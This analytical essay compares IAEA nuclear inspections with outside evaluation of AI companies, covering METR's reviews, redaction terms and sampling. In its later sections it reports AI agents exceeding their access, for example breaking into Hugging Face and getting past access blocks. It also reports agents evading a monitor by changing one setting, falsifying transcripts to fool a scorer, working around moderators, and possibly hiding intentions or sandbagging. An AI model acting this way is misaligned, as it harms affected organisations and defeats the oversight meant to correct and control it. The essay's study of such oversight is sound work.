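Until 1991 the IAEA concentrated on checking the nuclear material that countries declared. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but checks of its declared uranium did not reveal its large secret weapons programme, even though part of it was at a site inspectors visited regularly. Inspectors uncovered the programme after the Gulf War.

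The agency already had the right to demand a "special inspection" beyond declared sites. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, finds that it was reluctant to use that right, with only two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Such a demand could start a diplomatic crisis, so inspectors preferred informal "transparency visits", which both sides could call voluntary.

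In May 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which each state can add to its existing agreement. It gave inspectors three main things:

- **More information.** States also report on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. According to NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a US government fact sheet, they update their declarations every year and report exports every quarter.
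- **Environmental samples beyond declared locations.** Enrichment plants shed microscopic particles of uranium, and a wipe of dust can reveal them years later.
- **Complementary access.** The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* gives three purposes for these visits: to assure the absence of undeclared material and activities, to resolve a question or inconsistency, and to confirm that a closed facility really is closed.

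By May 2023, 135 NPT states without nuclear weapons had ratified an additional protocol to their IAEA safeguards agreements, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Where inspections under these protocols are routine, a request for one is less of an accusation, and a refusal is harder to explain.

### South Africa's first declaration

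South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, signed its inspection agreement on 16 September and submitted its inventory on 30 October. The inventory included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, but didn't mention weapons. Workers had finished melting down the uranium from South Africa's bombs ten days before the government signed the agreement. South Africa didn't have to explain where the uranium had been, so its declaration could satisfy the agreement without revealing that the country had built bombs.

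Other governments had long suspected a weapons programme, and the IAEA's members asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete. To do this, its inspectors reconstructed fifteen years of production. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, but neither creates nor destroys any. The uranium-235 that goes into a plant must therefore equal the amount in the product, the waste and any losses. If some is missing, the state may have hidden it.

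According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa first offered the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant. The IAEA team considered these insufficient, so it also obtained accounts, electricity figures since 1980, the records of a second plant and the history of imports. The rules required states to keep records for only five years, but many of the records the team obtained went back to the mid-1970s. The team made random checks across the whole set and examined periods of fluctuating output in detail.

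The calculation is very sensitive to the waste. Ignoring losses,

product = feed × (feed share − waste share) / (product share − waste share)

where each share is the proportion of uranium-235. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.711% and enriches some of it to 90%. If the waste contains 0.45%, the plant has made about 291 kg. If the waste really contains 0.42%, it has made about 325 kg. The difference is more than the IAEA's yardstick for one bomb, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

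The team found "apparent discrepancies" at both plants. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation explained that the pilot plant had no formal programme for controlling measurements of its waste, because managers thought the waste had little value. This explanation was plausible, but a state hiding enough uranium for a bomb could have given the same one.

The inspectors also checked whether the records were genuine. PNNL recounts that the FBI and agencies from other countries dated samples of the records and all confirmed the dates. One inspector, who recalculated the plant's operations by hand, never doubted the records because he came to recognise the habits of the people who had written them. His impression is weaker evidence than the dating, but fifteen years of mutually consistent figures on feed, output, shutdowns and electricity would have been very difficult to forge.

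In September 1992 the IAEA reported "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. By then its inspectors had visited the nuclear test site at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, which they had identified from information they received. The hosts said a metal building there was an air force store and workshop. The inspectors noticed a large concrete ramp on its floor, took environmental samples and found no evidence of nuclear tests.

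Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, explains that the building covered a test shaft and that the hosts had hidden the shaft under a stand for draining engine oil. The samples could not have exposed the deception because South Africa had never exploded a bomb there. Kelley, an American inspector on the 1993 team, dates the first visit to that year, although the IAEA had reported one in 1992.

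### The admission and what followed

On 17 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons programme's documents destroyed. Officials finished on 23 March, and the next day he told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Two inspectors already in the country visited some of the main facilities on 25 March.

The team's leader, Demetrius Perricos, later said that the agency would have had to announce the programme if the government had not, because South Africa's research reactor did not need so much highly enriched uranium. If he was right, the government gave up less by admitting the programme than it seemed to. But he said this with hindsight, and in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen notes that the agency's 1992 report mentioned no signs of a weapons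 programme.

South Africa promised in writing to give inspectors access anytime and anywhere. Because the bombs had already been dismantled, the inspectors compared the serial numbers of surviving parts with the bombs' construction logs and the lists made during dismantling. They also compared the weapons builders' uranium records with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had supplied the uranium and taken it back.

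The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that a closer study of the pilot plant's records had greatly reduced the discrepancy there. The team had also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the result was consistent with the declaration. But South Africa had kept no records of dismantling its first bomb, a demonstration device, or of the natural and depleted uranium it used in experiments. The second plant's discrepancy also remained unresolved, but that plant was designed to make fuel for power stations.

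| What South Africa did | Could a state hiding a bomb have done the same? |
|---|---|
| Joined the treaty and declared an inventory | Easily, as Iraq had |
| Placed its highly enriched uranium under inspection | Yes, if it kept some back |
| Admitted having had a weapons programme | Yes, by admitting only part of it |
| Promised access anytime and anywhere | Yes, until inspectors tried to use it |
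| Supplied fifteen years of consistent, datable records | Only with great difficulty |
| Opened sites that the inspectors had named | Only if it could clear or disguise them first |

The records and the access did most to persuade the inspectors. Perricos called access the most important thing in his experience. The admission gave them new places to look and new claims to check, but they still had to test it against the uranium accounts. The government may have destroyed the documents a week before inviting inspectors because it had more to hide, or because it didn't want anyone else to have instructions for a bomb. The inspectors themselves later had truckloads of the remaining papers burned in the desert.

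Kelley recounts that inspectors at Somchem, an ammunition plant near Cape Town, learned that engineers had tested depleted uranium for piercing armour. The official from the state arms company who was guiding them didn't know about the tests, and neither did the foreign ministry. Their incomplete account would have looked like concealment, but it resulted from ignorance.

South Africa adopted an Additional Protocol in 2002, and inspectors returned to the main sites in 2004. The IAEA did not formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until its statement for 2010, nineteen years after the first declaration.

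### How much a sample can show

Inspectors rarely have time to check every record or drum. If a share f of a large set is bad and an inspector draws n items at random, the chance that she finds at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The term (1 − f) is the chance that one item is good, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n are good.

| Share that is bad (f) | 30 drawn | 60 drawn | 300 drawn |
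|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 79% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% | 26% |

A sample of 60 items is enough to detect widespread cheating but not a rare, serious violation. The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises a bad item when she sees one. If 5% of items are bad and she recognises only half of the bad ones she sees, her chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60 falls from 95% to 78%.

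Suppose a performing host has falsified 5% of its records and a genuine host has falsified none. A random sample of 60 records will always be free of falsified ones with the genuine host, but only 4.6% of the time with the performing one. A clean sample is therefore about 22 times as likely with a genuine host, which raises an inspector's belief that the host is genuine from 50% to 96%.

If the host picks the 60 records, the formula no longer applies. A performing host that knows which records are false will leave them out, so genuine and performing hosts both produce a clean sample every time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the inspector's probability that the host is genuine should stay at 50%. An AI developer gives equally weak evidence when it chooses which test transcripts an outsider reads.

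A host can also influence the sample by making some items hard to reach. Perricos recalled thousands of drums of uranium waste on a South African hillside full of cobras and pythons. A random selection might have required someone to fetch the last drum in the last row. If inspectors had sampled only the front rows, a dishonest host could have put everything incriminating at the back.

If the host removes the bad records beforehand, the inspector will not find any, even by reading every record that remains. The inspector needs evidence from outside the set, such as a gap in the serial numbers or an electricity bill too large for the declared output. This is why the South African team spent so long on the uranium balance.

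### Managed access

Host states also have legitimate secrets, so the Additional Protocol lets them ask for managed access, which limits a visit to protect sensitive information but still lets inspectors settle their question. According to NNSA, the IAEA must agree to such arrangements when a state asks for them, protect confidential information and give the state a chance to answer questions.

Suppose inspectors want to know whether a hall full of secret machinery has been used to enrich uranium. The host covers the machines and switches off the computer screens. The inspectors measure radiation and wipe dust from the floor. The dust can show whether enriched uranium has been there without revealing how the machines work.

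In South Africa, the IAEA did not want its staff from countries without nuclear weapons to learn how the bombs were designed. Kelley had worked in the American weapons programme and held the necessary clearance, so he conducted the interviews that revealed design details. He then gave the agency's director a summary without those details.

The public learned less than the inspectors. South African officials would not publish the total amount of highly enriched uranium, arguing that publishing it would not help non-proliferation because they stored it all in one place. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, saw little sense in keeping the total secret when the country had already revealed at least six bombs' worth.

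A host can abuse managed access by defining its secrets so broadly that they include what the inspectors need to find out. South Africa set two limits in advance: inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers or the military systems for delivering the bombs. It had innocent reasons, since the suppliers had broken sanctions and a war in Angola had only recently ended. But at Somchem, the rule about suppliers also let officials avoid identifying computer codes for modelling explosions, which would have been useful for designing a more advanced bomb.

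Negotiating the limits can also give the host time to remove evidence. The protocol normally requires 24 hours' notice, or two hours for places on a site where inspectors are already working. Staff can carry off papers in that time, though they would struggle to remove every particle of uranium.

When a host refuses a request by citing secrecy, the inspector should ask for another way to answer the same question. A host protecting a machine's design can usually offer one, such as a dust sample or a measurement from the next room, while a host hiding the answer has reason to object to every alternative.

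### What makes a visit informative

A visit is informative only if the inspector chooses the sample and the host hands over the full list before knowing what she will pick. At Theresienstadt, the SS decided both what to disclose to Maurice Rossel, the Red Cross delegate, and what he would inspect.

The inspector must also be able to follow up on what she sees. Somchem's managers were not quite ready for the IAEA team in 1993 and showed it a publicity film to pass the time. In the film, the inspectors noticed a process for winding fibre into missile bodies. The same process can make rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The inspectors asked to see the workshop, but South Africa refused because centrifuges were outside the agreed scope.

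Kelley later learned that Somchem had made carbon-fibre rotors for a promising centrifuge programme. In 1992 the IAEA had seen centrifuge rotors at another site and reported that the programme had ended, so it had a reason to ask where the rotors came from. Kelley thinks a more assertive team might have prevented further spread of the technology. He writes that the equipment and documents disappeared, and that many South Africans joined the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya.

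Inspectors can test a declaration against data the host does not control. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's own samples indicated several operations, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. The agency demanded a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the NPT.

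The IAEA reported North Korea's refusal to the UN Security Council, so other governments could judge it for themselves. An inspector who cannot report a refusal may leave the public with a better impression of the host than her own. In its 1993 report on South Africa, the IAEA praised the authorities for arranging access to "all facilities that the team requested to visit". The team had visited Somchem, so the statement was accurate about the plant, but readers could not have known about the workshop.

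That refusal is publicly known largely because Kelley wrote about it. The IAEA had kept the detailed records of the visits to itself, and by 2004 it could find almost none of them. Some turned up in 2008, and a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

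## How outside evaluators work inside AI companies

IAEA inspectors work under a treaty, and if a state refuses them access, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council. Outside evaluators at an AI company work only under an agreement that the company can decline to sign. The terms of that agreement largely determine whether their review tests the company's account or only adds an outsider's name to it.

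Most outside evaluators have worked remotely, sending test questions to a model over the internet. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's premises or systems for a period, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice at AI companies to March 2026, when an employee of the non-profit evaluator METR spent three weeks trying to defeat the software Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). The software monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could escape it by changing one setting. An evaluator who had only read Anthropic's description of its monitoring would probably have missed this.

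### The terms of a review

| Term | The review tests the company's account if | The review adds little if |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Someone other than the company chooses | The company chooses and can drop a strict one |
| Scope | The evaluator can follow a finding wherever it leads | The company fixes the questions and the dates |
| Access | The evaluator uses the real systems and talks to staff privately | The evaluator reads what the company prepared |
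| Sample | The evaluator draws it from the full records | The company picks it |
| Publication | The evaluator needs no approval | The company can block or rewrite the report |
| Redaction | The company can remove only narrow kinds of information, and the evaluator can describe the gap | The company can remove anything without leaving a trace |
| Payment | The evaluator's income does not depend on the company | The company pays and decides on the next contract |
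| Withdrawal | The public learns that the company left | The company can leave without anyone knowing |

AI companies generally choose their own evaluators. In some older industries, the law decides who inspects. As Charnock and colleagues note, American slaughterhouses cannot legally operate without a federal inspector present, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. A new Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to retain an outside auditor every year but seems to let them choose the auditor.

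METR does not take payment for its evaluations, according to the *Featured Research* page on its website, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. It is funded by donations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company can still withhold access. Without access, an evaluator has much less to report, and one afraid of losing it could soften a report as easily as one paid a fee.

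Some outside reviews are critiques, in which the developer argues that its model is safe enough and the reviewer looks for flaws in that argument. Others are independent assessments, in which the evaluator chooses the question and gathers the evidence. In a May 2026 critique, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

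A critic works from the evidence in the developer's case and may never learn about results the developer left out. An independent assessor at least has a chance of finding them.

### A critique of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would sabotage the company's work, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic rated the risk very low, arguing that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

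METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) critiques the case Anthropic made in that report. On 20 August, Anthropic sent METR an unredacted draft, a critique by its own stress-testing team, samples from its alignment tests and the internal evidence for an earlier ruling on the model's autonomy. METR replied with an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would make a false answer riskier, and got permission to interview staff who had not seen the answers. It interviewed only one employee before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but one interview is very little evidence that nobody else would have disagreed.

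The checklist exposed an error. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. This mattered because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up, which would falsely reassure anyone who monitors its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, which METR caught by asking a question that the report had not prompted.

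Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small, justified and clearly marked, but asked Anthropic to summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between models. Anthropic then stated in its public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power. It kept the estimate secret, which METR considered appropriate. As in managed access, the public knew that an outsider had seen the secret material.

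METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It graded 16 claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with 2. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Among other things, METR still objected that a model might learn to pursue a bad goal without ever putting it into words, and that Anthropic had been too confident that recognising tests had not changed how the model behaved in them.

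Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, and it changed nothing. METR could not directly verify the figures on computing power, and Anthropic had selected most of the evidence. METR's review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's conclusion followed from what it showed METR, but weaker evidence that Anthropic shared everything relevant.

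### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, came closer to an independent assessment. METR chose to investigate whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and told it how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company on which non-public facts it could use, and then wrote the public report.

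METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, much as an intelligence analyst does when assessing a possible deceiver. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to comments. METR was more independent here than in some earlier arrangements, when it needed a company's approval to publish.

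A company could also withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Suppose a third of all AI developers join such a pilot and half of those leave after reading their private reports. One in five of the developers missing from the public report will then have left, and the rest will never have joined. Readers can't tell which developers left, so a missing name is weak evidence against any of them. If METR had announced the participants at the start, readers could have identified the companies that withdrew. The option to leave silently may have persuaded some companies to join, but it also protected any company that disliked what METR found.

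METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgment calls. A commenter on its summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Omitting claims it could not defend is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons hurts readers more, because companies have little reason to be open if readers cannot tell them apart.

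METR stands by its conclusions. Its admission of pressure is credible because an evaluator whose reputation depends on independence gains little by making it. Readers can trust what the report contains and assume that anything left out is more likely to be unflattering than flattering.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports what two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research learned on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on their own message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

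The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the one about whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct. It also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI said that a model first gained administrator access to the software store behind the message board on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. The investigators' evidence supported the July date, but checking the June date was outside their scope.

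According to OpenAI's public presentation, its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they broke into more of the company's infrastructure after 13 July. The report's scope excluded both, along with OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The report could therefore be entirely accurate and still leave readers unable to judge whether OpenAI should have anticipated the attack.

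The investigators planned to spend two days on site, from 29 to 31 July. For this visit and the next, they had about 285 transcripts of what individual agents thought and did. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion, so they could show how agents attacked but were a poor guide to how many of the agents on the message board joined in. After the investigators asked how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They pointed out in a second draft that the data was still incomplete, and OpenAI had them return on 15 and 16 August. For that visit, it searched for every agent that had used the main message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

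To test whether the larger set was complete, the evaluators drew 100 random messages from a separate copy of the board and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity in the period, although parts of many transcripts were missing. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, but faking a match between them would have taken a lot of work in a few weeks.

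AI agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts to test ways of fooling an automated scorer, so even records that a company supplies in good faith can contain false material.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. They had far more text than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. OpenAI gave them free use of the model, worth about $400,000. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it sometimes described an agent's deceptive behaviour too favourably. METR warned that it could not rule out that the model had misled them.

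OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private report, and the investigators paraphrased others. In their redaction statement, the investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

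### Whether the investigators were independent

Critics argue that evaluators cannot be independent while companies control their access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She was speaking about the industry in general, but the terms at OpenAI fit her description. The company set the dates, selected the first sample, controlled the redactions and influenced the tone, which shapes readers' impressions.

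The investigators acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting. But they stood by their substantive claims about the questions in scope. They also praised OpenAI for answering their questions and supplying more data when asked.

The investigators' defence is persuasive about the facts they reported. A company managing its image would have had reason to end the visit after two days, when they had seen only a sample it had chosen. OpenAI let them come back twice, and what they published was embarrassing. But a report complaining of missing data would also have embarrassed OpenAI, so the extra visits are only moderate evidence of openness. The defence also doesn't answer the objection about scope, because a company can avoid the questions it least wants asked even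 when investigators can stand by every answer they gave.

### What the companies promised and what they sought

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators with continuing access and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". As Charnock and colleagues describe his proposal, the company could remove information for reasons such as security or commercial sensitivity, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers signed a public letter that month asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection against retaliation.

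In October Reuters reported that the two companies had been asking for something different in private. As of 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks, both still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. They feared that an evaluation firm's staff might take trade secrets to a rival. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

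Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it kept the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither company flatly denied having asked for more control earlier, and the sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies had changed their positions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

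On 15 October Anthropic published its terms. NDTV, carrying a Reuters story, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover.

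SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic also announced Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as an embedded evaluator, but the details are still to be settled.

Amodei's promise holds for the upper two tiers but not for the first. Anthropic has fair reason to be cautious with an evaluator that has never handled its secrets. But if a company hosts several first-tier evaluators, it can publish the most favourable report and block the others, much as developers chose among private scores on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a risky model has a 30% chance of getting a clean report from any one evaluator. With three evaluators who judge independently, it has a 66% chance of getting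 at least one. Readers of a favourable first-tier report should therefore ask how many evaluators Anthropic hired and whether it has published all their findings.

### Three sets of terms in seven weeks

METR published several reviews of Anthropic that autumn under different terms.

| Date | Subject | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 before release | Review and edit the summary | METR signed off on the final text |
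| 20 October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | Veto or redact | No redactions and minor changes |
| 5 November | Speed of AI research at Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In September, METR (2026) had remote access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days of testing, and its summary appeared in Anthropic's system card. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October, five days after Anthropic announced the new tiers, but METR had taken on the review under the older terms. METR based it only on the company's internal report.

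Anthropic removed nothing in October, when it had a veto, but redacted heavily in November, when it had only redaction rights. At least in these cases, the company's rights over a review did not predict how much it removed. The sensitivity of the evidence probably mattered more, because the October reviewers had seen one document and the November team had seen how Anthropic's research worked.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about eleven weeks working with internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. From this evidence, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a speed-up of 1.7 times in an earlier system card, and that METR's estimate was higher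 because it included unreleased models.

Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hand rivals a roadmap. His explanation is more plausible than most appeals to secrecy, because a rival probably could use such information to build better models. But the public still lost a lot. METR notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second reader would be most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi regretted the removal of METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks because it would help to show whether the speed-up can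 continue.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust, even though they could not check the reasoning.

The finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the company was about to sell shares, and faster progress may attract investors as well as alarm the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, is better evidence. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A company gains nothing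 when an outsider suggests that it missed its own warning, and Anthropic's terms did not stop METR from publishing this.

McCandlish said the November assessment had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. No report from that programme appears to have been published by early November, so the public has not yet seen how Anthropic uses its redaction rights there.

### How much an evaluator should publish

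Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of disclosure. If the evaluator publishes nothing, the company may still fix the problems it was told about, but outsiders cannot know that a review took place. A statement that only confirms the review and gives its purpose and dates protects secrets equally well, but it can mislead because people may assume the result was good. A summary report describes the scope, access, main findings and limitations without the detailed evidence, so readers learn what the evaluator concluded but cannot check why. A detailed report adds the methods and evidence, but it takes more work to prepare and gives the company more to object to.

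They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact only narrow kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it intended to follow and report its progress.

The November assessment shows that a long report can still fall between the upper two levels. METR described its methods and reasoning at length, but for much of the best evidence, readers got only a description of what was missing.

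Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause for companies that would otherwise refuse to take part. The company could block the findings, but the evaluator would still publish the purpose and dates of the review. Readers would then know that an outsider had reviewed the company and that the company had blocked the findings. Under the terms of the Frontier Risk Report, a company that left early would have been left out of the record.

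## How disclosures compare with incidents, leaks and other outside records

A company that controls what evaluators publish still can't control every record of its conduct. The victim of a break-in keeps its own logs, courts can order a company to hand over files, and employees sometimes talk to reporters. Readers can compare these records with what the company had volunteered on the same subject. They should judge each statement by what the company knew at the time, since a statement that later proves wrong may have been an honest mistake.

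### What Exxon projected and what it said

The oil company Exxon studied climate change from the late 1970s, and in 2015 journalists published internal documents from that research. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes gathered all 16 available temperature projections that the company's scientists recorded in internal reports and journal articles between 1977 and 2003. The scientists had modelled some of the projections themselves and taken others from outside research.

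Supran and colleagues compared the projections with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections proved accurate. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched the academic and government models of the period. They also gave each projection a score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of assuming no warming)

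Exxon's warming projections scored 72% on average, where 100% is a perfect projection and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. For example, if a scientist projected 0.24°C of warming per decade and temperatures rose by 0.19°C, the score would be 1 − 0.05/0.19, or 74%.

The company's leaders told the public something different. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation".

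ExxonMobil responded to the study by saying that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and cited a 2019 court ruling in its favour. That ruling doesn't address the study's comparison, because the case was about whether the company had misled investors over how it accounted for the future costs of climate regulation. The company had a better objection to an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes, which compared internal documents with newspaper advertisements. Mobil, a separate company until the 1999 merger, had placed many of those advertisements. That objection doesn't apply to Raymond's statements, because he had run Exxon itself since 1993.

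One weakness of the study, which the company did not stress, is that a manager in 1982 could not have known that the projections would prove accurate. That excuse was much weaker by 1999, after two decades of warming. The researchers also had only the documents that had come to light, and others might contain lower projections. ExxonMobil could publish such documents at any time and would benefit from doing so. It has not, which suggests that there are few.

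A reader in 1999 could already have discovered most of this, because independent models gave about the same rate of warming and some of Exxon's scientists had published their work in journals. But the reader couldn't have shown that Exxon's managers had received the same warnings. The company circulated a briefing on the greenhouse effect to managers in 1982 and told them not to distribute it outside, and it took 33 years to become public. Checking a company's public claims against its own technical papers is much quicker than waiting for a leak.

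### Four cases from 2026

In 2026, AI agents from at least two developers entered other organisations' computer systems. These cases are useful for checking disclosures because those organisations have their own records.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face announced it first, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system and said it did not know which model was responsible. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

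In a second case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page, the agent got past repeated access blocks on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Officials were not aware of the agent accessing any personal information. OpenAI notified the Australian government.

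OpenAI's agents also wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Outside researchers made this public. Fortune (2026) reports that when the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. If so, the company knew about the activity and did not disclose it.

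In the fourth case, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

| Case | Event | Developer learned | Those affected heard from the developer | First public account | What prompted it | Later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
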